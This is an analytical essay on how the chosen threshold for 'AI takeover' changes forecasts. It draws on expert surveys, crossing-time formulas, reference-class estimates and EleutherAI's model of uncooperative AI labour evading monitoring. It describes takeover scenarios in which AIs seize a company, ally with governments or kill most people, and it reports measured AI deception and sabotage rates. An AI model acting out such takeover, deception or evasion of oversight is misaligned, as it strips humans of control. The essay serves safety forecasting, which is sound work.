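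The skeptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited policy responses to AI, but another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover", so that person's lower forecast doesn't show greater confidence that humans would stay in control.

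Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics. The researchers used this question to check whether the groups disagreed only about whether a small number of people would survive. They concluded that the disagreement was more fundamental, since a wide gap remained even when the event could include the survival of a large minority.

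### What the criteria left out

The institute had first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, in which an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That would include an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which people survive under a terrible and permanent regime. After interviewing experts, the researchers dropped dystopia because they couldn't write satisfactory criteria for whether one had occurred. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The choice is understandable because judges can count people far more easily than they can agree on what makes a society dystopian, although confirming a collapse would require waiting a million years.

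Greenblatt objected that these criteria covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would normally grow enormously after a takeover and whoever held power would keep some humans alive. In one example, AIs gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and spread their influence through trade and diplomacy. At first, mass killing would offend the human allies they need, and by the time they no longer need allies, it would serve no purpose. In another example, AIs kill nearly everyone but freeze and preserve fewer than a million people, then later give humanity a moderate share of resources. The population drops below the limit but may not stay there for a million years.

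The one-quarter figure is close to the estimates in his notes for Redwood Research. Given a takeover, he puts the chance of extinction within 300 years at around 25% and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die. He also suggests that less powerful AIs may kill more people, because they would find it harder to win otherwise. Deaths could therefore be a misleading measure of control. A threshold of 60% deaths might count a weak group of AIs that wins narrowly after a pandemic, or even one that fails, and miss a strong group that wins without violence.

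The Forecasting Research Institute accepted part of this criticism. It told Greenblatt that the main difficulty was specifying AI control of resources and power, and it acknowledges in its summary of the study that its definition of AI takeover may not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures.

One question in the study did concern power. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet this condition, AI must have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The comparison is imprecise because people's power varies by species. They could easily exterminate tigers, for example, but have failed for centuries to get rid of rats.

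| Question | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thinking by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the primary force | 2045 | 2450 |

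The wider set of bad outcomes comprises extinction, a halving of the population, and average wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

The dates for displacement are the most relevant to control. More than half of the concerned participants expected it by 2045, yet their median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was only 20%. Many of them evidently thought machines could become the dominant power without causing extinction or collapse, and some said displacement wouldn't necessarily be bad. The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at most thinking tasks this century but not to displace them until 2450, and three of the eleven said it never would. They argued that important tasks would still need humans, that physical abilities would lag behind mental ones, and that people might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely. A model that treats superior capability as takeover would, by their estimates,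 date takeover centuries too early.

### A 5% criterion for disempowerment

Another study by the institute produced a question with numerical criteria for a milder loss of control. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is a slightly edited copy of it on a prediction market that uses play money. The question resolves as yes if any one of five tests is met:

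- AI systems cut off at least 1% of a country's population from their financial assets, or domestic entities from assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more.
- In a liberal democracy, AI systems prevent at least 5% of citizens of voting age from taking part in a national election.
- AI systems restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for at least three months.
- AI systems restrict internet access for more than 10% of a country's population for at least three months.
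- AI systems legally restrict the access of more than 5% of a country's citizens to some kind of housing or employment for at least a year.

The question includes real figures for comparison. About 2.5% of the American voting-age population has lost the vote because of a felony conviction, and the voting test requires AI to exclude about twice that proportion. About 0.2% of Americans appear on a sex offender registry, which can limit where they may live, and the threshold for the housing test is about 25 times that proportion.

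These percentages measure how many people lose something, whereas a control threshold concerns how much power machines have. If a government ordered an AI system to strike its opponents from the electoral roll and the system removed 5% of voters, the test would arguably be met, but the government would have gained the power rather than the AI. The test can also be met on a small scale, since 15,000 exclusions would suffice in a democracy with 300,000 citizens of voting age. A commenter on Manifold complained that the criteria were far from what most people would understand by disempowerment, which sounded more like AI taking over a national government.

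The question can at least be answered. It sets a level for each test and a duration for most of them, and journalists or courts could establish the facts within a few years. A modeller might use its five outcomes as early signs in a scenario, but would also need to record whether officials can overrule the systems responsible.

### How far wording explains the forecasts

The 22 participants disagreed less when the definition was broader. The concerned group's median estimate was about 170 times the skeptics' for existential catastrophe, 32 times for the deaths of 60% of humanity, and less than five times for the wider set of bad outcomes. Part of the gap between the two groups therefore depends on how extreme an event the question describes.

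The questions describe different events, so this does not show that people react to phrasing. Anyone who reasons consistently will give a higher probability to a set of outcomes than to one member of it. The deaths question also includes some events unrelated to machine control. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, gave it 1.5%, against 0.2% for existential catastrophe. He noted that 60% was a far lower bar than extinction, and that a lethal virus made by bad actors using AI would probably count.

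The difference between two medians also does not show how far individuals changed their answers. For example, three forecasters might give 5%, 20% and 50% on one question and, in the same order, 32%, 21% and 51% on another. The median rises from 20% to 32%, but two of the three forecasters changed their answers by only one percentage point.

The time people spend on a question can also affect their answers. The researchers asked twice, in almost the same words, about a pair of escalating AI disasters before 2030. When concerned participants had about ten minutes, the disasters were among the events that would most increase their fear of existential catastrophe. When they had about an hour, their median forecast of catastrophe given the disasters was 17%, lower than before. If nearly identical questions can produce opposite results, a modest difference between the answers for two definitions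 is weak evidence about either definition.

The participants' explanations give the clearest evidence of how a question's wording affects forecasts. One question asked whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside controlled conditions. Blake gave this a 15% chance, but wrote that he would be "far, far lower" if a model had to do these things unprompted in the real world. Another skeptic, James, also pointed out that the question required only the ability. Blake's comment shows the effect of requiring models to do these things rather than just be able to, although he didn't put a number on the lower forecast.

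The 34% chance that Manifold has shown for administrative disempowerment cannot be compared with any of these figures, because the forecasters, deadline and events all differ. To measure the effect of a definition, researchers would need to randomly assign similar forecasters to groups and give each group a version of the question that differs in one condition. One group could estimate the chance that AIs will be able to disempower humanity by 2100, another the chance that they will have done so, and a third the chance that they will have done so irreversibly. With enough people in each group, the drop from one version to the next would show how much of a takeover forecast depends on each condition.

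## How the chosen level changes dates and probabilities

Researchers have to estimate how a definition affects forecasters' answers from differences between groups of people. In a simulation, the modeller can measure the effect exactly by applying several thresholds to the same runs. If growth is steady, a short formula gives the date each threshold is reached, without any simulation.

### Crossing times under steady growth

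Suppose that the machines' resources, *M*, grow exponentially at rate *a*, and that human resources, *H*, grow exponentially at rate *b*. The machines' share *s* is *M*/(*M* + *H*), and the human share is 1 − *s*. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds, which for a share of 20% are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds equal *M*/*H*, so they grow at the difference between the two rates, *g* = *a* − *b*:

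*s*/(1 − *s*) = [*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀)] × exp(*gt*)

Here *s*₀ is the share at the start and *t* is the time since then. Taking logarithms and solving for the moment when the share reaches a threshold θ gives the first crossing time:

*t* = [ln(θ/(1 − θ)) − ln(*s*₀/(1 − *s*₀))] / *g*

Machines can reach a 50% share of resources without human resources shrinking. If human resources grow by 3% a year while the ratio of machine to human resources doubles every six months, a machine share that starts at 5% reaches 50% after about two years. People then own roughly 6% more than at the start.

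The same mathematics has long been used to study technological substitution, in which one product displaces another. *Killer Technologies* (2019) describes how Fisher and Pry modelled it in 1971. They plotted the odds of the new product's market share on a logarithmic scale against time and got a straight line. They also pointed out that the speed of a substitution reflects the imbalance between the competitors, not the pace of technical progress. *Evolutionary Model of a Anonymous Consumer Durable Market* (2013) derives the same curve for two products when one has a constant advantage over the other. For AI, the constant advantage is an assumption. If the machines' advantage grew with their share, as in self-reinforcing growth, the later crossings would come sooner than the formula predicts.

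The table gives crossing times for an invented case in which the machines start with 5%.

| Threshold | Doublings of the odds needed | Odds double every six months | Odds double every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 6.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 25% | 2.7 | 16 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 4.2 | 25.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 90% | 7.4 | 44.5 months | 7.4 months |
| 99% | 10.9 | 65 months | 10.9 months |

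Two modellers who disagree about whether control requires 10% or 99% would date the takeover almost five years apart if the odds double every six months, but less than ten months apart if the odds double every month. Disputes over the level therefore matter less for dates when growth is fast.

The effect of changing the threshold also depends on its starting level. With six-month doubling, raising the threshold from 45% to 55% delays the crossing by three and a half months, while raising it from 89% to 99% delays it by almost 22 months. The share grows fastest at 50%, by about 2.9 percentage points a month, and slows to about 0.1 points a month at 99%.

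The chosen level matters for strict definitions such as Greenblatt's "effectively all power". AI's share takes another 20 months to go from 99% to 99.9%, and 20 more to reach 99.99%. A rule that required humans to be down to a billionth of all resources, as in one of his scenarios, would put the takeover about 17 years after the start, and a rule that required 100% would never be met.

An error in the starting share shifts every date by the same amount. If the machines' odds are a tenth of what the modeller thinks, so that they start with about 0.5% instead of 5%, they cross each threshold 3.3 doublings later. That is 20 months with six-month doubling. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) makes the same argument about the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. On the trend METR had then measured, a tenfold measurement error would change the arrival time of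 a capability by only around two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found faster growth, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that pace, a tenfold error would change the arrival time by about ten months.

### Why definitions matter more for short forecasts

The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra seems to reach the opposite conclusion in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She warns that if people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily "double or triple" their median forecast.

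Cotra's example is her own definition of fully automated AI research, a milestone reached when firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and replaces it with three milestones that apply to any economic sector. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output, as it already would in chess.

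For AI research, Cotra expects adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that. If "a couple" means two, the forecasts are two, four and five years. Someone who switches from adequacy to parity doubles their forecast without changing their mind about AI. If adequacy were 20 years away and the gaps were the same, switching from adequacy to supremacy would only change the forecast from 20 years to 23.

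In the crossing-time formula, faster growth shortens the gap in months between reaching two thresholds, but it doesn't change the ratio of the times taken to reach them. Reaching 99% takes about 2.6 times as long as reaching 50% in both columns of the table. The ratio does depend on the starting share, so a choice of threshold that hardly affects a forecast when machines have a tiny share can dominate a forecast made later, when their share is larger. From a starting share of 0.1%, reaching 50% takes 1.2 times as long as reaching 25%. From 5% it takes 1.6 times as long, and from 20% almost five times.

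New evidence can change a forecast less than the choice of level does. The AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is close to Cotra's parity, but restricted to coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, with no change to the definition. That shift of about a year and a half is smaller than Cotra's gap between adequacy and parity.

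The simulation behind that forecast also contains a chosen level, which is the amount of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an Automated Coder would require. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the original model set this level using METR's measurements of task length. A higher level would have given a later date on the same growth path.

Cotra's milestones also expose a limit of the formula, which assumes that every unit of a resource belongs either to machines or to people, so the two shares add up to 100%. This assumption works for land or money but not for contributions to output, because people and machines often need each other. Cotra points out that farming would produce nothing without people and would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without modern machinery. A modeller who treated both losses as shares of the harvest would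 count most of it twice.

In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra discusses a milestone closer to takeover, which is AI that could sustain itself without people. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach it within ten years, but she describes it as a late milestone and suggests forecasting weaker ones. For example, forecasters could estimate how many people a given population of AI systems needs to keep it running. An analyst can vary this threshold from millions of skilled workers down to none, and Cotra expects the weaker versions to be more directly relevant to policy.

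### Shares that level off

Under the formula, the share eventually crosses every threshold below 100%, so the chosen level changes only the date. If the share instead settles at a plateau, it never crosses thresholds above that plateau. Models of how products spread usually include a plateau, which *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of such models, calls the potential market size, or saturation level. The survey adds that models of substitution have consistently used the logistic curve, in which growth accelerates and then slows, because real technologies tend to spread that way.

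With a plateau at *K*, the ratio *s*/(*K* − *s*) grows steadily instead of *s*/(1 − *s*). Suppose the machines start at 5% with a plateau of 40%, as in the imagined economy, and this ratio doubles every six months. Their share reaches 10% after about 7 months and 25% after 21, but takes more than four years to reach 39%. Growth slows similarly in EleutherAI's central run because the plateau is near 25%. The uncooperative share crosses 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour matches human labour in AI development but takes more than five years to pass 20%.

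The level of the plateau is hard to infer from early data. After seven months, the machines' share is 9.7% in the economy with the 40% plateau and 10.6% in one with no plateau. An observer who could measure the share only to within a few percentage points couldn't tell the two economies apart, although only the one with no plateau will reach a 50% threshold for takeover.

When runs in an ensemble level off at different shares, the estimated probability of takeover depends on the chosen threshold. For example, 1,000 runs might all start at 5% and grow as above, with the share levelling off at 8% in 400 runs, 25% in 300, 40% in 200 and 70% in 100. The table shows the percentage of runs that reach each threshold.

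| Threshold | By month 18 | By month 28 | However long the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last column, raising the threshold from 10% to 20% makes no difference, because no run levels off between those two levels. Raising it from 20% to 30% halves the probability of takeover, and above 70% the probability is zero. So the effect of changing the threshold depends on where the runs level off. A modeller who checks only 10% and 20% would wrongly conclude that the choice of threshold hardly matters.

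If the share grew six times as quickly, the machines would reach each plateau sooner, but the last column would not change.

### Deadlines

Most forecasts have a time horizon, such as 2100 or the end of the simulated period, and a run that crosses the threshold later doesn't count. At a threshold of 30%, the same runs give a probability of zero by month 18 and 30% by month 28, as the first two columns of the table show.

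If there is a deadline, the chosen level can matter even without a plateau. Under the original formula, with a starting share of 5% and a deadline of five years, the share reaches 50% in time only if the odds double at least every 14 months, and 99% only if they double at least every five and a half months. If the modeller considers every doubling time from 3 to 24 months equally likely, the probability of crossing before the deadline is 100% for a threshold of 10%, 93% for 25%, 53% for 50%, 24% for 90% and 12% for 99%. All of these runs would cross all five thresholds if they continued for long enough.

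If the modeller were instead sure that the odds double every month, the share would pass 99% within a year and all five probabilities would be 100%. Fast growth therefore makes the chosen level less important for probabilities too, as long as the share doesn't plateau.

The probability of takeover under a strict threshold may be low either because the machines' share stops growing before it reaches the threshold or because the simulation ends while the share is still rising. The probability alone doesn't show which happened, but a longer run would.

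### Fluctuations and duration

Real shares would also rise and fall by chance, as AI systems fail, companies go bankrupt and governments change their policies. This raises the question of whether the rule applies to the whole run or only to its end.

Suppose the machines start with a 20% share and the logarithm of their odds moves up and down at random, with no trend. If 16% of runs end the decade with a share above 50%, then about 32% of runs have reached 50% at some point during the decade, because a run that reaches 50% is equally likely to finish above or below it. A rule based on first crossing therefore counts twice as many takeovers as a rule based on the final share. A program that checks the share only once a year will miss some brief crossings, so its total will be a little lower. With unlimited time, every such run would cross every threshold below 100%.

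Fluctuations can also push a share over a threshold above its plateau. Suppose the share has settled at an average of 40%, and each year's value varies independently around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The chance of exceeding 50% in any one year is about 2.3%, but the chance of doing so at least once in 50 years is about 68%. Over that period, a 50% rule would probably record a takeover even though the average share stayed at 40%.

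Requiring the share to stay above the threshold largely removes these false alarms. The chance of two consecutive years above 50% at some point in the 50 years is about 2.5%, and the chance of five in a row is less than one in a million. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because companies don't replace all their servers and contracts every year, so one year with a high share would tend to be followed by another.

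A long period above the threshold does not prove that AI control is secure, because it can happen by chance. If the AI share has no trend and starts exactly at the threshold, about one run in five will spend at least 90% of its time above it. To distinguish secure control from chance, the modeller would need branched runs like those that test for irreversibility.

The duration requirement also excludes takeovers that begin near the end of a run. In a 50-year run with a five-year requirement, a share that first crosses the threshold in year 47 can't qualify, even if it stays above the threshold until the run ends. The modeller must either extend the run or report such cases separately, and must also choose whether to date the takeover from the start or the end of the five years.

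### An expected share instead of a threshold

A forecaster can avoid choosing a level by estimating the average share of resources that machines will control. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) estimated this share for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, as a fraction of the resources otherwise available to humans. He uses "takeover" to mean this fraction, not an event.

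Freitas-Groff's method relies on reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to give a starting estimate, or base rate. An insurer, for example, prices a new driver's policy using other drivers' accident records. He argues that forecasters do better when they start with a base rate and then adjust it. For the share of resources, he used four classes, each with several estimates that he combined into weighted averages. These are his figures for the first 50 years.

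| Reference class | What it measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly "superintelligent" species | Share of resources, such as land, taken from other species | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Governments and corporations | Their share of spending, jobs and assets | 20.0% | 29.4% |
| AI in the economy | Extrapolations of the work and output that AI could automate | 30.5% | 55.8% |
| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms society | 13.7% | 9.2% |

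The species class requires the most judgement. Humans have taken over a great deal of land, but other clever animals haven't, so Freitas-Groff also divides the human figures by the number of great ape species (8) or of primate species (450). He does the same for extinctions. About half of megafauna (very large animal) species died out after humans arrived, which gives 6% when divided by 8 and 0.1% when divided by 450. He also assumes that an AGI would act faster than early humans did, and uses estimates of computing speed to work out how much human history corresponds to 50 years of AGI.

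His overall range for the share is 5% to 60%, with an arithmetic mean of about 16% and a geometric mean of about 26%. The arithmetic mean is the safer of the two, because the geometric mean is difficult to reproduce from the averages in the table. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the four classes' odds is only about 5%, and he gave the species class more weight than the others, which should lower the result further. His equivalent figure for the first ten years is 0.8%.

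Freitas-Groff's figures for human extinction are much lower. They range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% and 4%. He bases them on a partly different set of classes, which includes known threats such as asteroids, serious defects in consumer products, and past inventions that seemed dangerous. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the estimate for inventions depends heavily on the probability he assumed before looking at the record. He describes the exercise as rough and doesn't recommend treating the results as the final word. Even so, the gap between the two sets of figures fits Greenblatt's view that AI could gain great power without causing extinction.

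The expected share of control doesn't determine how likely a takeover is. An expected share of 20% could mean a 20% chance that machines control everything and an 80% chance that they control nothing, or it could mean that they will certainly control 20%. A 50% threshold gives a takeover probability of 20% in the first case and 0% in the second, while a 10% threshold gives 20% and 100%.

The probability that machines reach a threshold can't exceed their expected share divided by that threshold, because otherwise the runs that reach it would alone raise the average above the expected share. With an expected share of 20%, the chance that machines reach 50% is at most 40%. It equals 40% if they have a 40% chance of holding exactly half and otherwise hold nothing.

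If a modeller plots the probability of takeover against every threshold from 0% to 100%, the area under the curve equals the expected share. The expected share is therefore an average of the takeover probabilities at all thresholds, each weighted equally. In the ensemble of 1,000 runs above, the long-run expected share is 25.7%, although the chance of reaching 50% is only 10%. Equal weighting means that a rise in share from 0% to 10% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 55%. That makes sense if each extra percentage point of resources matters equally, but much less sense if people lose control at some particular point.

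Freitas-Groff's average also combines a share of resources, from the species class, with the probability of an event, from the inventions class. He acknowledges that these are different ways of thinking about the question. He also notes that takeover in his sense is broader than existential risk, because AI control of resources could increase humanity's potential. People might still direct what the AI does with those resources. If his 16% is read as an expected share, the chance that machines end up with at least half of the resources could be anything from zero to about 31%.

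## A published case, the 10% line in EleutherAI's model

EleutherAI's simulation model of AI governability uses a threshold and draws some of its inputs from evidence about real AI systems. In the central run, the uncooperative share of AI development labour starts at 5% and settles near 25%. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain inputs, the share ended below 10% in 35% of the resulting worlds. It classed the other 65% as high-risk. David Johnston, who led the work, presents the model as a proof of concept for an early warning system. He cautions that the inputs are too uncertain to treat any one trajectory as the likely one.

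### Two pools of labour and a clock without dates

In the model, people supply a fixed amount of AI development labour, *H*₀, and AI systems supply a growing amount, *A*. When *A* equals *H*₀, which EleutherAI calls parity, removing the AI systems would cut progress in AI development by roughly half. When *A* is twice *H*₀, removing them would cut it by about two thirds. Each run starts with five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour, because EleutherAI estimates that AI now speeds up developers by about 20%. Anthropic's staff report a 50% gain, but EleutherAI reduced this figure by a guessed amount because METR had found that developers overstate such gains.

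AI labour is cooperative if it supports human oversight and uncooperative if it resists that oversight, and each kind tends to produce successors like itself. EleutherAI classifies labour by task rather than by system, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks adds 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. A task counts as uncooperative if a later audit with better tools would flag it.

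The model measures progress by how much AI labour has grown and doesn't forecast how fast it grows. The measure is *σ* = ln(*A*/*A*₀), where *A* is the amount of AI labour and *A*₀ is the amount at the start. One unit of *σ* is about 1.44 doublings. This works if the pace of AI development affects both pools equally. If everything happened twice as fast, the uncooperative share would change twice as much each month, but AI labour would also double twice as often, so the change per doubling would stay the same. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore follow the same path. EleutherAI converts that path into dates by assuming that AI labour doubles every five months.

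### The equation for the uncooperative share

With *u* for the uncooperative share and *u*′ for its change per unit of *σ*, the main equation is as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

*u*′ = *γ* × [(1 − *x*)*G*/*F* − *u*]

*G* is the uncooperative labour that would appear if nobody intervened, and *x* is the fraction of it that detection and repair intercept. *F* is all new AI labour, so (1 − *x*)*G*/*F* is the uncooperative fraction of new labour. The uncooperative share of the existing pool rises when this fraction is higher than the share and falls when it is lower. The turnover rate, *γ*, is how quickly new labour replaces old, and it affects how fast the share changes but not the level at which it settles. EleutherAI sets *γ* at 1.75, assuming that a major model release about every six months replaces half of the training pipeline.

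New uncooperative labour has three sources:

*G* = *k*(1 − *u*) + *jh* + *ru*

The first term is leakage from cooperative AI, which sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident. The leakage rate *k* is the fraction of cooperative AI's effort that accidentally goes into producing them. The second term is leakage from people, at rate *j*, where *h* is human labour divided by AI labour. As AI labour grows, *h* shrinks towards zero. The last term is the uncooperative pool reproducing itself. At a relative reproduction rate (*r*) of 1, it reproduces as effectively as the cooperative pool.

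Total production is

*F* = (1 − *u*) + *h* + *ru* − *δxG*

The final term subtracts the labour that interception destroys. An output filter discards the offending work, whereas retraining can turn a misbehaving system into an equally capable cooperative one. EleutherAI sets the destroyed fraction, *δ*, at 0.7.

The intercepted fraction *x* changes during a run as three stocks change: problems that developers have found and fixed, problems they have found but not fixed, and evasion, which covers everything that keeps misbehaviour hidden. It equals the first stock divided by the sum of all three. People and cooperative AI find problems, and developers fix them at a constant rate. Evasion grows when uncooperative AI works to hide misbehaviour, but it also grows without that effort as systems become larger, more automated and therefore harder to check.

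At the starting values (*u* = 0.05, *h* = 5, both leakage rates = 0.062 and *r* = 1), *G* is 0.059 + 0.310 + 0.050, or about 0.42. Detection and repair intercept 28% of this, leaving 0.30. Total production is 5.92, so about 5.1% of new labour is uncooperative, and the share barely changes at first.

Human leakage supplies most of *G* at this point, and self-reproduction supplies only 12%. If the share were still 5% once human labour was negligible, self-reproduction would supply 46% of *G*, and 8.2% of new production would be uncooperative. This is why EleutherAI predicts that the trend in observed misbehaviour will bend upwards as AI takes over AI development, unless policy changes.

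### Inputs and evidence

EleutherAI varied seven inputs at random and held the rest at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI (*k*) | 0.062 | 0.006 to 0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22 to 0.95 in the others |
| Leakage from people (*j*) | 0.062 | 0.045 to 0.085 |
| Relative reproduction of uncooperative AI (*r*) | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| Productivity of evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
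| Fraction of misbehaviour that monitoring covers today | 50% | 30% to 90% |
| The same fraction in the long run, if cooperative AI dominates | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | one third to 3 |

It then discarded draws in which coverage would now be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year.

The starting share of 5% is the observed misbehaviour rate, 2.5%, divided by the 50% coverage. EleutherAI based the observed rate on two sources. OpenAI's monitoring of real use found deception rates from about 4.8% for o3 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and Google DeepMind's audits found that Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated coding and research runs. The sabotage rate fell below 1% in more natural scenarios. The coverage figure has weaker support. Monitors in test environments caught between 30% and 90% of agents' hidden side tasks, and organisations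 detect about 43% of cyber intrusions themselves. If the observed rate were 5% and coverage 30%, the starting share would be 17%, well over the 10% line.

Nobody has measured leakage directly, so EleutherAI assumed that the present share is steady and calculated the leakage rate that would keep it steady. This is why the worked example gives almost exactly 5%. The repair rate has a firmer basis, since known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months across five recent Anthropic model cards (the reports that accompany new models) when auditors applied the same test to successive models.

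Those cards also support one of the model's predictions, that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI model than earlier ones did. Scores for a given AI model tended to rise from one card to the next, but the AI systems that judged the behaviour also changed, so harsher judging could explain some of the rise. The result is not direct evidence about whether the share will pass 10%.

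A more consequential assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself. EleutherAI acknowledges that most misbehaviour today doesn't, but makes the assumption because it expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagated itself, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The central run's high-risk result therefore depends on self-propagation becoming more common than it is today.

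### When runs cross 10% and 20%

On the central path, AI labour equals human labour after about a year. The 10% crossing comes about 1.4 years later, when AI labour is ten times human labour. The 20% crossing comes more than five years after parity, only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour.

The slowdown follows from the equations. Once human labour is negligible and the stocks of monitoring and evasion have settled, an uncooperative share of 10% captures about 12.1% of new production. The share rises by 3.7 percentage points per unit of *σ*, or roughly every seven months. At 20%, it captures 20.6% of new production and rises by only one point in the same time. At 25%, it captures almost exactly 25% and stops growing.

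Most sampled worlds that go badly do so faster than the central path. Among those that end above 20%, the median first crossing of 20% comes about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter of these worlds cross 20% within about five months of parity and the fastest tenth at around parity, while the slowest quarter take more than three years. The median matches the central path's 10% crossing only by coincidence, because the two figures describe different sets of runs and different levels.

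All of these dates depend on the five-month doubling time. EleutherAI considers three to seven months plausible, which would put the central path's 10% crossing between 10 and 23 months after parity. The percentage of worlds that end above the line is much less sensitive to the pace, because EleutherAI runs each world until *σ* reaches 220 to find where the share settles. That is about 317 doublings, or more than 130 years at five months each, and no real economy could grow so much. A world therefore counts as high-risk if it drifts over 10% after a century, but not if it rises to 12% and then returns to 8%.

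About 12% of the high-risk worlds never reach 20%. High-risk worlds make up 65% of the ensemble, so roughly 8% of all worlds settle between 10% and 20%, and 57% end higher. Doubling the threshold from 10% to 20% therefore lowers the probability of crossing it by only eight percentage points, but it delays the crossing on the central path by about four years or more. EleutherAI doesn't report how many worlds cross 50%. The central path never reaches 30%, so a modeller who set the threshold at 30% or 50% would class it as safe.

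Developers would also observe a much lower rate than the true share, which is what the 10% line refers to. When the true share reaches 10% on the central path, monitoring covers a little under half of it, so the observed rate is between 4% and 5%. At the 25% plateau, monitoring covers only about a third, so the observed rate is around 8%. If a regulator applied the 10% line to observed misbehaviour, the central path would never cross it.

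The direction of the observed rate is more informative. In EleutherAI's model, 60% of the worlds where observed misbehaviour at parity was at or below today's level ended well, compared with 29% of those where it was above. When AI labour had reached five times human labour, the corresponding shares were 79% and 22%. But a low observed rate never proves that a world is safe, because every good path in the ensemble had a bad counterpart whose observed rate stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

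### What the 10% line marks

EleutherAI calls the exact level of its 10% line "not especially meaningful" but says policy should keep the uncooperative share below some threshold. The line could mark a loss of control, a high risk of one, or the limit of what the model can describe.

The 10% line is a poor marker of lost control. At 10%, cooperative AI still does nine times as much development work as uncooperative AI. The uncooperative tenth might also lack a common purpose, because the share would be 10% whether one system in ten misbehaved all the time or every system misbehaved in one task out of ten. EleutherAI doubts that accidental leakage would form a coherent team. It says it analysed crossings of 10% instead of full takeover because the model doesn't represent loss of control especially well.

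EleutherAI intends the 10% line to mean high risk, which is sensible because cooperative AI helps people find and fix misbehaviour, and as its share falls, people lose some of their ability to recover. However, the model has no formula that converts the uncooperative share into a probability of takeover. A world that settles at 11% gets the same label as one that reaches 100%. A world at 9% doesn't get the label, even if the uncooperative work is concentrated in the systems that check all the others.

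A better reason for a line somewhere in this region is the limit of the model's validity. EleutherAI built the model for worlds with much more cooperative than uncooperative AI labour. As the two pools become more equal, events that the model leaves out could decide the outcome. Uncooperative AI might attack or capture cooperative AI instead of just hiding from it, and cooperative AI might run out of capacity to suppress its rival. Either would make the uncooperative share rise faster. But developers who saw so much misbehaviour might move money from building AI to making it safe, which would slow or reverse the rise.

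These omissions make the date of a 50% crossing a weak prediction, since we can't tell from the model whether it is too early or too late. The 25% plateau has the same problem because it also lies outside the region for which EleutherAI built the model. The 10% crossing is better supported because the share stays inside that region until then. But EleutherAI doesn't show that the errors become serious at 10% rather than at 7% or 15%.

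Fixed policy also limits the model below the 10% line. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) also models a race in which a constant share of labour goes to oversight. It suggests measuring how quickly oversight research gets harder and how much extra labour helps, as well as its funding. In EleutherAI's equations, an hour of monitoring work is always equally productive. If finding new problems became harder over time, a constant share of labour would provide less coverage, and the central path would cross 10% sooner.

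### What would keep the share below the line

EleutherAI tested which single changes would bring the central path's plateau below 10%:

- Leakage from cooperative AI would have to fall from 0.062 to about 0.03.
- Relative reproduction would have to fall from 1 to below 0.7.
- Monitoring would have to become about three times as effective, through extra investment or because it turns out to be easier than expected.
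- The repair rate would have to rise about sixfold. Even an extremely high rate would bring the share down only to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

Changing the starting share, human leakage or people's skill at monitoring made no lasting difference, because human labour becomes negligible and the runs converge.

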